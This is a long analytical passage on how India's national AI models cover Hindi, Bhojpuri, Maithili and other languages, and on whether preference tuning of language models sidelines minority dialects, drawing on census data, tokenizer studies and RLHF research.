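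The Eighth Schedule of India's constitution lists 22 languages, up from 14 in 1950. Its legal effects are small. The listed languages are represented on the commission that advises on official languages, and Article 351 treats them as sources for Hindi. Unlike Norway's Language Act, the Schedule doesn't guarantee any language a share of official text. But governments also use the list to decide matters such as which languages candidates may use in the main civil service exam, and developers of language technology have adopted it.

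The constitution sets no criteria for adding a language to the list. Parliament added Maithili, from northern Bihar, by amendment in 2003. Bhojpuri has nearly four times as many speakers but is still not on the list, despite repeated campaigns.

### How the census counts Hindi

Census workers ask people to name their mother tongue. In 2011 they collected 19,569 different answers, many of them variant spellings or names of places and communities. Officials sorted these into 1,369 mother tongues and grouped the larger ones into 121 languages. Sharma and colleagues describe the original answers as more than 19,000 dialects, and *The Indian Indigenous AI Model Map* (Madgula, 2026) makes the same mistake.

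| Mother tongue in 2011 | Speakers (millions) | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, named as such | 322.2 | Hindi |
| Bhojpuri | 50.6 | Hindi |
| Rajasthani | 25.8 | Hindi |
| Chhattisgarhi | 16.2 | Hindi |
| Magahi | 12.7 | Hindi |
| Awadhi | 3.9 | Hindi |
| Total for Hindi, with about 50 others | 528.3 | Hindi |
| Maithili | 13.6 | Maithili |

The census's official grouping counts 43.6 per cent of Indians as Hindi speakers, but only 26.6 per cent named Hindi as their mother tongue. Even the lower figure may be too high, because people who speak Awadhi or Magahi at home may well answer "Hindi", the language of their schooling. *Linguistic Resources for Bhojpuri, Magahi and Maithili* (2020) puts the number of Magahi speakers at 20.7 million, far more than the census does. It also argues that Magahi is not a dialect of Hindi and is more closely related to Bengali and Odia.

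The 2011 language figures are still the latest because the government postponed the 2021 census. The main count, which includes the question about mother tongue, is due in February 2027. The 2011 language tables were not published until 2018.

### Which languages the national models cover

The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, gives developers subsidised computing power. By July 2026 it had selected 20 proposals, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones, as the news agency ANI reported in *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, and BharatGen, a publicly funded project led from IIT Bombay, are among the best-known recipients.

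| Model | Indian languages | Scheduled languages left out |
|---|---|---|
| BharatGen PARAM-1 (2025) | Hindi | The other 21 |
| BharatGen Param-1-7B | Hindi and 14 others | Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Manipuri, Santali, Urdu |
| BharatGen Param2 (2026) | All 22 | None |
| Sarvam-M (2025) | Ten in fine-tuning | Assamese, Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Maithili, Manipuri, Nepali, Sanskrit, Santali, Sindhi, Urdu |
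| Sarvam 30B and 105B (2026) | Ten favoured in pretraining, 22 in tests | None in tests |
| Chariot-1 speech model (2026) | Ten | The same 12 as Sarvam-M |

Chariot-1, launched in November 2026, consists of a text model and a speech model. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports a ministry statement that lists English and ten Indian languages for the speech model but doesn't list the text model's languages. The text model may cover more, since its developers designed a shared alphabet for 12 Indian scripts and the ten languages need only nine.

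Covering more languages doesn't mean treating them equally. BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026) reports a training total of about 22 trillion tokens but doesn't break it down by language. EKA-1, another of the mission's models, also covers all 22 languages. Its developer describes it as tailored to banking, financial services and cybersecurity, and IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) gives no results for any language.

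Sarvam-M and Chariot's speech model cover the same ten languages: Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil, Gujarati, Kannada, Odia, Malayalam and Punjabi. Sarvam AI says in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* that it favoured "the 10 most-spoken Indian languages" in pretraining. If it means the same ten, the description is wrong, because in 2011 Urdu and Bhojpuri each had about 51 million speakers, more than Kannada, Odia, Malayalam or Punjabi. Unlike Urdu and Bhojpuri, each of the ten is the main official language of at least one state, with a government, schools and newspapers that produce text in it.

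Hindi dominates some models more than others. It made up 28 per cent of the Indian-language prompts for Sarvam-M, less than its share of speakers, and the other nine languages had 8 per cent each. PARAM-1 was trained on no Indian language except Hindi. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless presents it as a model of equitable representation for Indian languages.

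These models may still understand some Bhojpuri. It is written in Devanagari, so a language classifier can easily mistake a Bhojpuri page for Hindi and add it to the corpus by accident. No developer can say how much Bhojpuri gets in this way.

### Where the Hindi comes from

The Hindi text for PARAM-1 came from scanned books, a large web collection called Sangraha, and translations from a government-funded project called Udaan. In a second training phase, 30 per cent of the text consisted of matching pairs of English and Hindi sentences. Pundalik and colleagues kept only documents that a classifier rated as high quality. They also separated documents by language to avoid *code-mixing*, the use of two languages in one text, although they had described it as a feature of Indian speech that other models neglect.

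Sarvam's approach depends more on translation and on other models. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* describes how the company fine-tuned a French model, Mistral Small. The company collected English prompts and used small Llama models to translate about a third of them into the ten languages. Experts in each language had helped train these Llama models. Half of the translations were in formal language and native script, a quarter were mixed with English, and a quarter were in Latin letters, which many Indians use for messages.

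Of the models the company tried, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 wrote the best answers in formal language, averaging more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 9. None of the models wrote good answers in mixed or Latin-script language, so the company converted formal answers with its own translation programs. Sarvam-M's colloquial Hindi is therefore largely formal Hindi that a program rewrote.

Tuning still helped people who type Indian languages in Latin letters. On a school mathematics test in Indian languages, Mistral Small scored 82 per cent in native scripts and 44 per cent in Latin letters. Sarvam-M, the tuned version, scored 92 per cent in native scripts and 82 per cent in Latin letters.

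Sarvam generated synthetic data for every category of pretraining text for its newer 30B and 105B models. Its own test of Indian languages uses 110 English prompts translated into all 22 scheduled languages, in both native and Latin script. Google's Gemini 3 compared the answers with those of other models, and Sarvam 105B won 90 per cent of the comparisons on average. The test treats native script as formal and Latin script as colloquial, but both people and models can write very formal Hindi in Latin script.

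### How formal does it sound?

*The Invisible Gap* (2026) tested Hindi, Telugu and Kannada that four international models wrote in Latin letters. The Hindi scored between 0.76 and 0.84 on an automatic measure of meaning, higher than the Telugu or Kannada. One native speaker of each language also scored a sample of the answers, and the paper concludes that such writing fails where automatic measures rate it a success. A high automatic score is therefore weak evidence that a model's Hindi sounds natural. The study had only one reader for Hindi, so it can't show how common the problem is, and it tested no Indian models.

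Models can also get the mixture of Hindi and English wrong. Readers in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) found a model's mixed sentences fluent, but the model often used Devanagari where people would type in Latin letters.

Ordinary Hindi is hard to define. In interviews for *What is India speaking* (2014), 24 north Indians tried to speak only Hindi, yet on average 18 per cent of their words were English. But all of them said they were fluent in English, and most Hindi speakers are not. A farmer in Bihar might find *dūrbhāṣ*, a formal Sanskrit-based word for "telephone", as unhelpful as a sentence full of office English, so a model that replaces such words with English ones mainly serves people in cities.

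### Gaps between Hindi and its neighbours

The newest comparison, *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026), counts the tokens in 2,009 sentences that professionals had translated into many languages. It divides each language's count by the English count, so 1.5 means 50 per cent more tokens than English.

| Tokenizer | Hindi | Awadhi | Magahi | Bhojpuri | Maithili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
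| GPT-4 | 4.78 | 4.77 | 4.69 | 4.69 | 4.88 |
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 1.57 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.77 | 1.76 |
| Sarvam 30B and 105B | 1.31 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.64 |

GPT-4's tokenizer cut Devanagari into roughly single characters, so all five languages did about equally badly. The gap appeared when tokenizers began to include common Hindi words as tokens. With Sarvam's tokenizer, the same text takes 12 per cent more tokens in Awadhi than in Hindi, 20 per cent more in Bhojpuri and 25 per cent more in Maithili. All these languages need fewer tokens than they did with GPT-4, but Hindi improved the most. Maithili does worse than Bhojpuri even though it is one of the 22 scheduled languages Sarvam designed the tokenizer for.

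Arimbur and colleagues note that they measured only the number of tokens, not the quality of answers. Evidence on quality comes from earlier papers. In *DialUp!* (2025), a baseline translation model scored 33.4 on Hindi, 17.2 on Magahi, 10.1 on Bhojpuri and 7.7 on Maithili. *UPDESH* (2025) suggests that better fine-tuning data can narrow such gaps. A small Llama model's score rose from 14.8 to 32.3 in Bhojpuri and from 9.3 to 26.2 in Maithili with the paper's synthetic Indian-language data, but the comparison doesn't include Hindi.

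Sharma and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini could identify the dialect of a sentence, using 11 dialects from the Hindi and Odia areas. The general models scored about 20 out of 100, while a small Indian model that the researchers had trained for the task scored 89.8. A model can understand a sentence without identifying its dialect, but the general models also made translation mistakes. Gemini translated a Sirmouri question about keeping pets as "Do you have any such animal with you?" The test doesn't include Bhojpuri, Maithili, Magahi or Awadhi.

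The gap also exists in speech recognition. *Dialect Matters* tested an off-the-shelf Hindi recogniser on recordings from across India. The reported word error rate was 50 per cent for Hindi and between 70 and 77 per cent for Maithili, Magahi, Bhojpuri and Awadhi. The reported character error rate was between 75 and 79 per cent for all five, with Hindi still lowest. Character error rates are usually lower than word error rates, so the two labels may be swapped. The recogniser did worse even on Khari Boli, the dialect on which standard Hindi is based, than on recordings labelled as Hindi.

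None of these experiments compares a current Indian model's answers in Hindi and Bhojpuri. Sarvam's own test includes Maithili, but the company's announcement gives only averages across languages.

### The dispute over Hindi

Supporters of Hindi as a link language argue that Indians from different states should be able to speak to each other in an Indian language. In 2011, about 57 per cent of the population reported Hindi as a first, second or third language, compared with about 11 per cent for English. English also tends to favour families who can pay for private schools. Amit Shah, the home minister, said in 2022 that Hindi should be an alternative to English, not to local languages.

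Opposition to Hindi is strongest in the south, where the main languages belong to a different family. Protests began in 1937, when the Madras government made Hindi compulsory in some schools. As the 1965 deadline for ending the official use of English arrived, riots in what is now Tamil Nadu left about 70 people dead by the official count. In 1967, Parliament guaranteed that English would remain until every state that had not adopted Hindi as an official language agreed to drop English.

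The southern objection is mainly about fairness. If the central government works in Hindi, people who grew up speaking Hindi have an advantage in exams and jobs, the head start Haugen warned about. English is foreign to everyone and useful abroad. Southerners also point out that pupils in the north seldom learn a southern language in return. The 2020 national education policy asks schools to teach three languages but doesn't require Hindi to be one of them. Tamil Nadu, whose state schools teach two, still regards the policy as a way to bring Hindi in. In 2025 the central government withheld school funds in a dispute over the policy.

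The census grouping makes Hindi look closer to a majority language. In 2025 Tamil Nadu's chief minister, M. K. Stalin, argued that Hindi had swallowed northern languages such as Bhojpuri and Awadhi. "Swallowed" is too strong, since Bhojpuri has 50 million declared speakers, but these languages have lost much of their place in schools and formal writing. Many of their speakers also regard Hindi as their own language and as a way to a better job.

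Four of the ten languages that developers favour are southern. The southern states have secured a place for their languages in Indian models, as they did in the constitution, while no state government works in Bhojpuri.

### Bhashini and Vaani

The government launched Bhashini, a public translation and speech service, in 2022. Part of its purpose is to reduce officials' need for a link language by translating between languages such as Tamil and Hindi. Other apps can connect to it, and volunteers can contribute recordings and translations. Much of the research behind it comes from AI4Bharat at IIT Madras. Madgula reports that AI4Bharat's translation system covers the 22 scheduled languages.

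Vaani collects speech by district instead of working from the official list of languages. The Indian Institute of Science and its partner ARTPARK run the project with funding from Google. They show people pictures and ask them to describe them in their own language. They planned to record about 150,000 hours of speech from a million people, covering every district. The Vaani recordings in *Dialect Matters* carry 30 labels, including Angika, Bajjika, Khortha and Surjapuri, which rarely appear in other collections.

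Such data can greatly reduce speech recognition errors. *Annotated Speech Corpus for Low Resource Indian Languages* (2022) found that recognisers adapted to Awadhi, Bhojpuri, Braj and Magahi made almost half as many errors as Hindi recognisers. That experiment used a small collection separate from Vaani, which is much larger and could plausibly reduce errors further.

Some of Bhashini's work has reached a national model. Sarvam-M was trained partly on BPCC, a collection of translated sentences that AI4Bharat assembled partly with Bhashini funding. PARAM-1 used Sangraha, another AI4Bharat collection. But these collections centre on scheduled languages, and the published descriptions of the Sarvam and BharatGen text models do not name Vaani as a source. According to the government's press office, PIB, Sarvam's speech recogniser covers all 22 scheduled languages and mixed speech, while its speech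 generator covers 11 languages. Bhojpuri is not a scheduled language, so coverage of all 22 does not guarantee support for its speakers.

Vaani's recordings are also harder to use in a text model. Only part of them has been transcribed, and the speakers are describing pictures, so they use few of the words that people need for a loan or a court case. A speech recogniser trained on the transcribed part could transcribe the rest, but its developers would first have to choose a spelling for languages that many speakers have never learned to write.

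## Does tuning to a national majority push internal minorities aside?

Governments usually defend national models as protection against American and Chinese ones. Speakers of minority dialects can make the same argument against the national model. If people in Lisbon lose something when a chatbot answers in Brazilian Portuguese, people in the Azores also lose something when it answers in the Portuguese of Lisbon, and a government that takes the first complaint seriously needs a reason to dismiss the second.

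Kymlicka (1998) argues in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* that Western majorities restrict immigration to protect their own society and culture, but often call a national minority illiberal when it tries to limit settlement in its homeland. Kymlicka uses "national minority" to mean a group that had its own institutions, language and territory before a larger state absorbed it, such as the Sámi or the Basques.

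### Minorities within minorities

An *internal minority* is a minority within a group that claims recognition or self-rule. Green's *Internal Minorities and their Rights* (1994) was an early work on such groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that protecting a group from the larger society can strengthen its most powerful members against its weaker ones. Leaders may also exaggerate how united the group is, because that helps their case. Most of the debate concerns women, religious dissenters and sexual minorities, but the reasoning also applies to language.

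Kurdish has more than 40 million speakers across several states and has faced systematic political suppression. According to Platzgummer and colleagues, two of its varieties, Sorani and Kurmanji, now have a modest amount of language technology, while Southern Kurdish, Hawrami and Zazaki have almost none. A company that announces support for Kurdish could deserve some praise and still be offering many Kurds a variety they don't speak.

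Kymlicka distinguishes *external protections*, which a group claims against outsiders, from *internal restrictions*, which it claims against its own members. He defends only the protections. Critics reply that external protections can lead to internal restrictions. For example, self-government may let a community's leaders pass membership rules that discriminate against women.

Kymlicka also argues that a state's language policy can leave a minority powerless without violating any member's individual rights. This argument makes the strongest case against national models. They look like purely external protections because they forbid nobody to speak dialect. Yet when a ministry brings a model into schools and offices to protect the national language, the model writes the majority's variety, because most of the training text and most of the raters favour it. Speakers of other varieties may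 still write as they like, but the model works better for them if they write like the majority, and their own variety is used less in another part of public life.

Some groups have a stronger claim than others. The Sámi are a national minority in Kymlicka's sense, and can argue that the state owes them institutions in their own languages. Dialect speakers in Mainz have no history of separate institutions, but they can still expect a public service to understand them.

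### How a majority of raters can remove a dialect

The step in training that most resembles a vote is preference tuning. A reward model normally relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that converts scores into choices:

P(rater prefers answer A to answer B) = exp(reward of A) ÷ [exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)]

The odds of choosing A therefore depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Suppose raters compare equally helpful answers, one in the standard and one in a dialect, and 80 per cent choose the standard. The odds are 4 to 1, so the reward model learns a reward gap of ln 4, or about 1.39, in favour of the standard.

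The assistant is then tuned to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. As Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, explain, developers subtract a penalty for moving away, whose size depends on β, as in Apertus's tuning. The best possible solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

probability before tuning × exp(reward ÷ β)

For a choice between standard and dialect, this means

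odds after tuning = odds before tuning × (share of raters for the standard ÷ share for the dialect)^(1/β)

The table assumes a model that already chose the standard four times out of five before tuning.

| Raters who prefer the standard | Odds of a standard answer, β = 1 | Odds of a standard answer, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 55% | 4.9 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| 80% | 16 to 1 | 4.2 million to 1 |

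With a β of 1, the dialect's share of answers falls from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent, even though 20 per cent of raters preferred it. The share falls because tuning adds the raters' preference to one the model already had. With a β of 0.1, the dialect disappears, and even a slim majority of 55 per cent has a large effect. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case, in which the model discards minority opinions completely, *preference collapse*.

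Direct preference optimization also has this problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the method makes the same assumption about pooled preferences and has no theory of whose preferences count. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, pushes the model to write dialect about a fifth of the time if a fifth of the example answers are in dialect.

### Why the real effect is smaller

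The formula describes the result of tuning to the optimum, but developers stop long before that. Raters also seldom compare two answers that differ only in dialect. If one answer is more accurate, most people will presumably choose it whichever dialect it uses, so the reward model gets a weaker signal about dialect.

The question can also reveal which variety the user writes, so a reward model can learn to prefer the standard after standard questions and dialect after dialect ones. If dialect speakers rate the answers to dialect questions and 70 per cent choose the dialect, the reward gap for those questions is ln(7/3), or about 0.85, in the dialect's favour. But if the general pool of raters also judges the dialect questions, the majority's preference prevails there too. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested favoured standard answers even to questions in African American English,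 at least in text generated by rules. People who switch to the standard before writing to a chatbot, as many Nynorsk users do, give the model no sign of their own variety.

A more basic objection is that national majorities have done very little of the rating. For Amália, Apertus and Fanar, existing models served as judges. Any dialect preferences those judges have did not come from a poll of Portugal, Switzerland or Qatar. The majority's variety reaches the national models mainly through the corpus and the example answers. The calculation is therefore more a warning to teams planning to collect ratings from their own citizens than an explanation of how existing national models lost their dialects.

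### What pooled preferences leave out

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains what a reward model does when its raters disagree. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the data. The rater's identity is usually part of the hidden context, because developers pool judgments anonymously.

"Distributional Preference Learning" proves that, if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting measure that here means the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to another one. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to help American pupils apply to university. Most of its customers are well off, and few of them want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay for university, so the chatbot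 learns to mention it less. This benefits the richer users slightly but deprives the poorer ones of information they may need to afford a degree.

The example matters for dialect because a vote doesn't show how much each person stands to gain or lose. Suppose standard answers are worth one point more than dialect answers to 80 per cent of users, but ten points less to the other 20 per cent, who struggle to read the standard. Standard answers make people 1.2 points worse off on average, but win 80 per cent of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people with weak preferences choose less consistently, which helps the minority a little, but standard answers would still win about 58 per cent of the comparisons.

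Counting everyone's preference equally has its merits, because nobody has a reliable way to compare how strongly different people feel. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring how long raters take, since people tend to choose faster when they feel strongly. The method can recover the average preference of a mixed group. It might work less well for dialect, because people who rarely see their dialect in writing may read it slowly, and the method could then underestimate how strongly they feel.

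Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that the reward model should learn a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. Developers can then treat a wide range as a sign that something divides the raters. In a test on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, the method detected the conflict between the two. It could flag answers that split raters by dialect, but developers would still have to decide what to do about them.

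Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward model serves a group worse the smaller the group is and the more its preferences differ from everyone else's. They tested this by training one reward model on the preferences of two user groups with opposing tastes, both simulated by GPT-4. The table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
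|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A two-to-one majority was enough to reduce the reward model's accuracy for the minority to chance. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80 per cent of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. The tuned model wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short, although a review can easily be both positive and short.

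These groups were designed to disagree, and the questions gave no sign of which group was asking. Real dialect speakers agree with everyone else about most of what makes an answer good, and their questions often show which variety they use. The proof applies most directly to dialect speakers who write in the standard variety, and to differences in values that don't show in a question.

### Do minorities lose in practice?

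*Values.* *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which collected conversations between 1,500 people and 21 models, has the best experiment on a minority within one country. The researchers took the model that a random group of participants rated highest, treated it as the choice for everybody, and checked how the rest had rated it.

When 100 white Americans chose the model, the average rating across the American sample tended to be slightly better than when a representative group of 100 chose, but people who were not white were worse off. A developer who looked only at the national average would have preferred the all-white group. Whichever model won, a large share of people would have preferred another.

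This evidence shows that a national average can improve while a minority is worse off, but it comes from choosing between finished models rather than tuning one. The American sample also had only about 300 people, all English speakers, and the groups differed in ethnicity rather than dialect.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreement among 15,000 people, whom the polling company YouGov recruited in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests and chose between answers that expressed different values. If the request came from somebody struggling with a loss, one answer might appeal to faith and another to the healing effect of time. The researchers placed each person on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from economic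 and physical security to self-expression.

Answers from 21 language models hardly varied, although people's answers varied widely within every country. In English, all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41 per cent of people's scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models' answers became more traditional in Hindi.

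Most participants were near the middle of both scales, so the models did not reflect the typical person in any of the five countries. Many of the people the models served badly may belong to their country's majority. National tuning could bring a model closer to these people and still leave out people far from the middle. The main results describe individuals rather than regions or language groups, and the Swiss survey about Apertus's Charter was too small to compare language regions.

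There is plenty of evidence that models do worse in minority dialects, but much less that national tuning made them worse at those dialects. More often the smaller group has gained, but less than the larger one. This happened to Indian and Nigerian players with fine-tuning in Ryan and colleagues' experiment, and to Bhojpuri with Sarvam's tokenizer.

Tuning can still harm a minority if it improves the model less for them than for the majority. If pupils with Bokmål as their main written language get a good writing assistant and Nynorsk pupils get a mediocre one, the Nynorsk pupils have a new reason to switch to Bokmål. To find out whether tuning makes anyone worse off in absolute terms, a team would have to ask minority speakers to judge the same model before and after tuning. The published results for Amália, Borealis and Apertus don't include that comparison.

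### Who decides what counts as good Ukrainian?

A country can also leave the judgment to experts. Ukraine is building a national model called Siaivo ("glow") on Google's Gemma 3, with the telecoms company Kyivstar responsible for funding and infrastructure. InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026) reports that a committee of more than 70 experts is assessing the model in four areas: language, culture and history, ethics and law, and science and technology. About 90 public institutions, universities and media organisations are supplying text, and the state archives have provided more than ten terabytes. The government plans to open the model to users in January 2027 and use it in its public services app, Diia, and its education app, Mriia.

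Ukraine has a strong claim to external protection, because Russian governments restricted and belittled its language for centuries. But Ukrainians don't all speak the same way. The western mountains have distinctive dialects, and many people speak *surzhyk*, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian that teachers have long treated as a fault. Others speak Crimean Tatar, Hungarian or Romanian at home. InternetUA reports that the tests check for discriminatory answers, but it doesn't mention dialects or explain how the experts were chosen. A linguist on the committee might well mark surzhyk as an error, and Mriia would then correct pupils who speak it, as teachers do in class.

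An expert committee has an advantage over a pooled vote because it can accept a regional word even if most raters have never heard it, and it can publish its reasons. The result depends on who sits on the committee and how much power it has over the engineers.

For *Addressing Historical and Contemporary Inequalities in Low-Resource Languages*, Antonijević Ubois (2026) interviewed ten people who work on language technology for Serbian, which has five dialects and two alphabets. Antonijević Ubois recommends giving scholars of language and society an equal say over data, evaluation and governance, and warns that leaving dialects out of datasets keeps their speakers marginalized. One interviewee, a philosopher of language, had asked for more women writers in a corpus and found that some colleagues were more concerned with budget and computing limits. All ten interviewees were specialists, so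 the study provides little evidence of what ordinary dialect speakers would ask for.

The problem can persist even when the minority itself makes the decision. Platzgummer and colleagues want community organisations to audit models, but warn of "internal language-policing", in which one faction decides what counts as authentic regional speech. The dispute over Rumantsch Grischun shows that small communities can also quarrel bitterly over a standard.

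### The case for answering in the standard

Political philosophers had much the same argument about schools and offices before language models existed. In *The rights of internal linguistic minorities*, Patten (2005) contrasts "nation-builders", who stress what people gain from sharing one language, with "language maintainers", who want to preserve vulnerable languages. Nation-builders may accept temporary help for people who don't know the national language well, but they usually oppose giving people who are fluent in the majority language a right to public services in a minority language.

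A chatbot that understands dialect and answers in the standard language comes close to the nation-builders' compromise. It gives dialect speakers access, and its answers are useful outside their region. Language maintainers would object that a variety needs public use to survive, which a chatbot doesn't provide if it only understands the variety.

Blaschke's survey of German dialect speakers suggests that many dialect speakers want something like this compromise. But nearly all German dialect speakers learn Standard German at school, so the result may not apply to an older Moroccan who never learned written Arabic. The researchers compared respondents from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but not those from smaller regions such as South Tyrol. Like a national average, a survey average can also hide a minority, in this case people who do want answers in dialect.

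Some speakers disliked ChatGPT's bad imitation of their dialect, which is another reason for caution. A public office that sends out a caricature of local speech could do more harm than one that sticks to the standard language. That risk is a good reason not to release a poor dialect model, but only a weak argument against improving it with speakers' help.

Defenders of national models also argue that minorities would do worse with a global one. Antonijević Ubois's interviewees said that multilingual models handle Serbian only superficially, and one had asked a commercial model for jokes about Serbs and received deeply offensive material. But national models don't necessarily produce better text. Another interviewee said that Serbia's state-funded AI institute had trained a model on machine-translated OpenAI material, and that the model invented words as a result.

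Test results are mixed. Apertus did better than Llama on Romansh, but Amália did worse than Gemma on varieties of Portuguese. A national model seems most likely to help a minority when its developers deliberately collected text in that minority's variety, as Apertus's did for Romansh.

### What developers could change

Rater quotas, the most obvious remedy, do not change the calculation above if they match the population. If dialect speakers make up 20 per cent of the country and 20 per cent of the raters, they are still outvoted 4 to 1. Romansh speakers, at 0.5 per cent, would be outvoted 199 to 1. Giving dialect speakers half of the total weight would reduce the reward gap to zero, but the model would keep the preference for the standard that it had before tuning. It makes more sense to assign raters by question, so that dialect speakers judge the answers to dialect questions.

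Quotas also achieve nothing if every answer on offer is in the standard variety. Zhang and colleagues found this problem with values. When they sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time on average. Asking the model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60 per cent. Standard tuning methods learned minority preferences much better with these more varied answers, and asking one model for varied answers worked better than sampling from 21 models. A developer could similarly ask for answers in different language varieties, provided the model can write them competently.

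The researchers used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from the five countries, and they balanced the raters by age, gender and ethnicity. A national team could also balance raters by region and home language.

Training a separate reward model for each group keeps a minority's judgments from being lost in the average. Chakraborty and colleagues' method groups raters by their choices, trains a reward model for each group, and then, at every step, tunes the assistant for whichever group is currently worst off. With one pair of simulated groups, the minority preferred the tuned model's answers to the original model's 60 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent after ordinary tuning with a majority of ten to one. The majority's preference for the tuned model was also slightly higher, at 57.5 per cent compared with 55.1. The test used only 50 prompts, so the small differences mean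 little, but the minority's gain is fairly large.

Always helping the worst-off group has two drawbacks in a country with many dialects. A very small group with unusual tastes could shape the model for everybody, and the groups may be hard to find. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that developers cannot identify hidden types of rater from choices between two answers and need rankings of at least three. Asking raters which dialect they speak would be simpler.

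*Separate models* for each variety would go further, because one group's ratings could no longer affect another group's model. But they would split an already small supply of text, and each would need its own tests and updates. Developers of a Kurdish model would still have to choose among Kurdish varieties. Separate models make the most sense for languages like North Sámi, which has its own institutions and spelling, and the least for a chain of neighbouring dialects with no clear borders.

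Answering in the user's variety avoids choosing one variety for the whole country, but someone who writes in dialect may not want a reply in it. A setting that users can change would help, though few people change the default. The office running the chatbot could ask users once at the start which variety they want and save the answer.

Developers would also need to check that the replies are really in dialect. Platzgummer and colleagues mention a proposed *Dialect Fidelity Score*, meant to detect standard text with a few regional words added. GPT-4o-mini's Bavarian would probably have failed this test.

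*Publishing dialect gaps* would show whether any of the other remedies had worked, though it would not improve a model directly. Platzgummer and colleagues suggest that governments require developers to report the gap or reward them for reducing it. They also think the EU's AI Act could help, because a public office's AI system that fails to understand people who write in dialect might violate their right to non-discrimination.

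Platzgummer and colleagues define the gap as the difference between a model's scores on a dialect and on English. For internal minorities, the comparison with the national standard matters more, because a Portuguese model could come to handle Lisbon Portuguese as well as English while making no progress on Azorean Portuguese. Developers should publish the scores as well as the gap, since a gap can also shrink because the model got worse at the standard.

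Good tests are expensive but affordable for a state. One carefully reviewed test in 29 languages cost nearly 80,000 dollars at market rates, or about 2,800 dollars per language. That is a small fraction of the 5.5 million euros Amália received for its first phase. But Norway's experience with the 25 per cent rule for Nynorsk suggests that publishing test results may not be enough.
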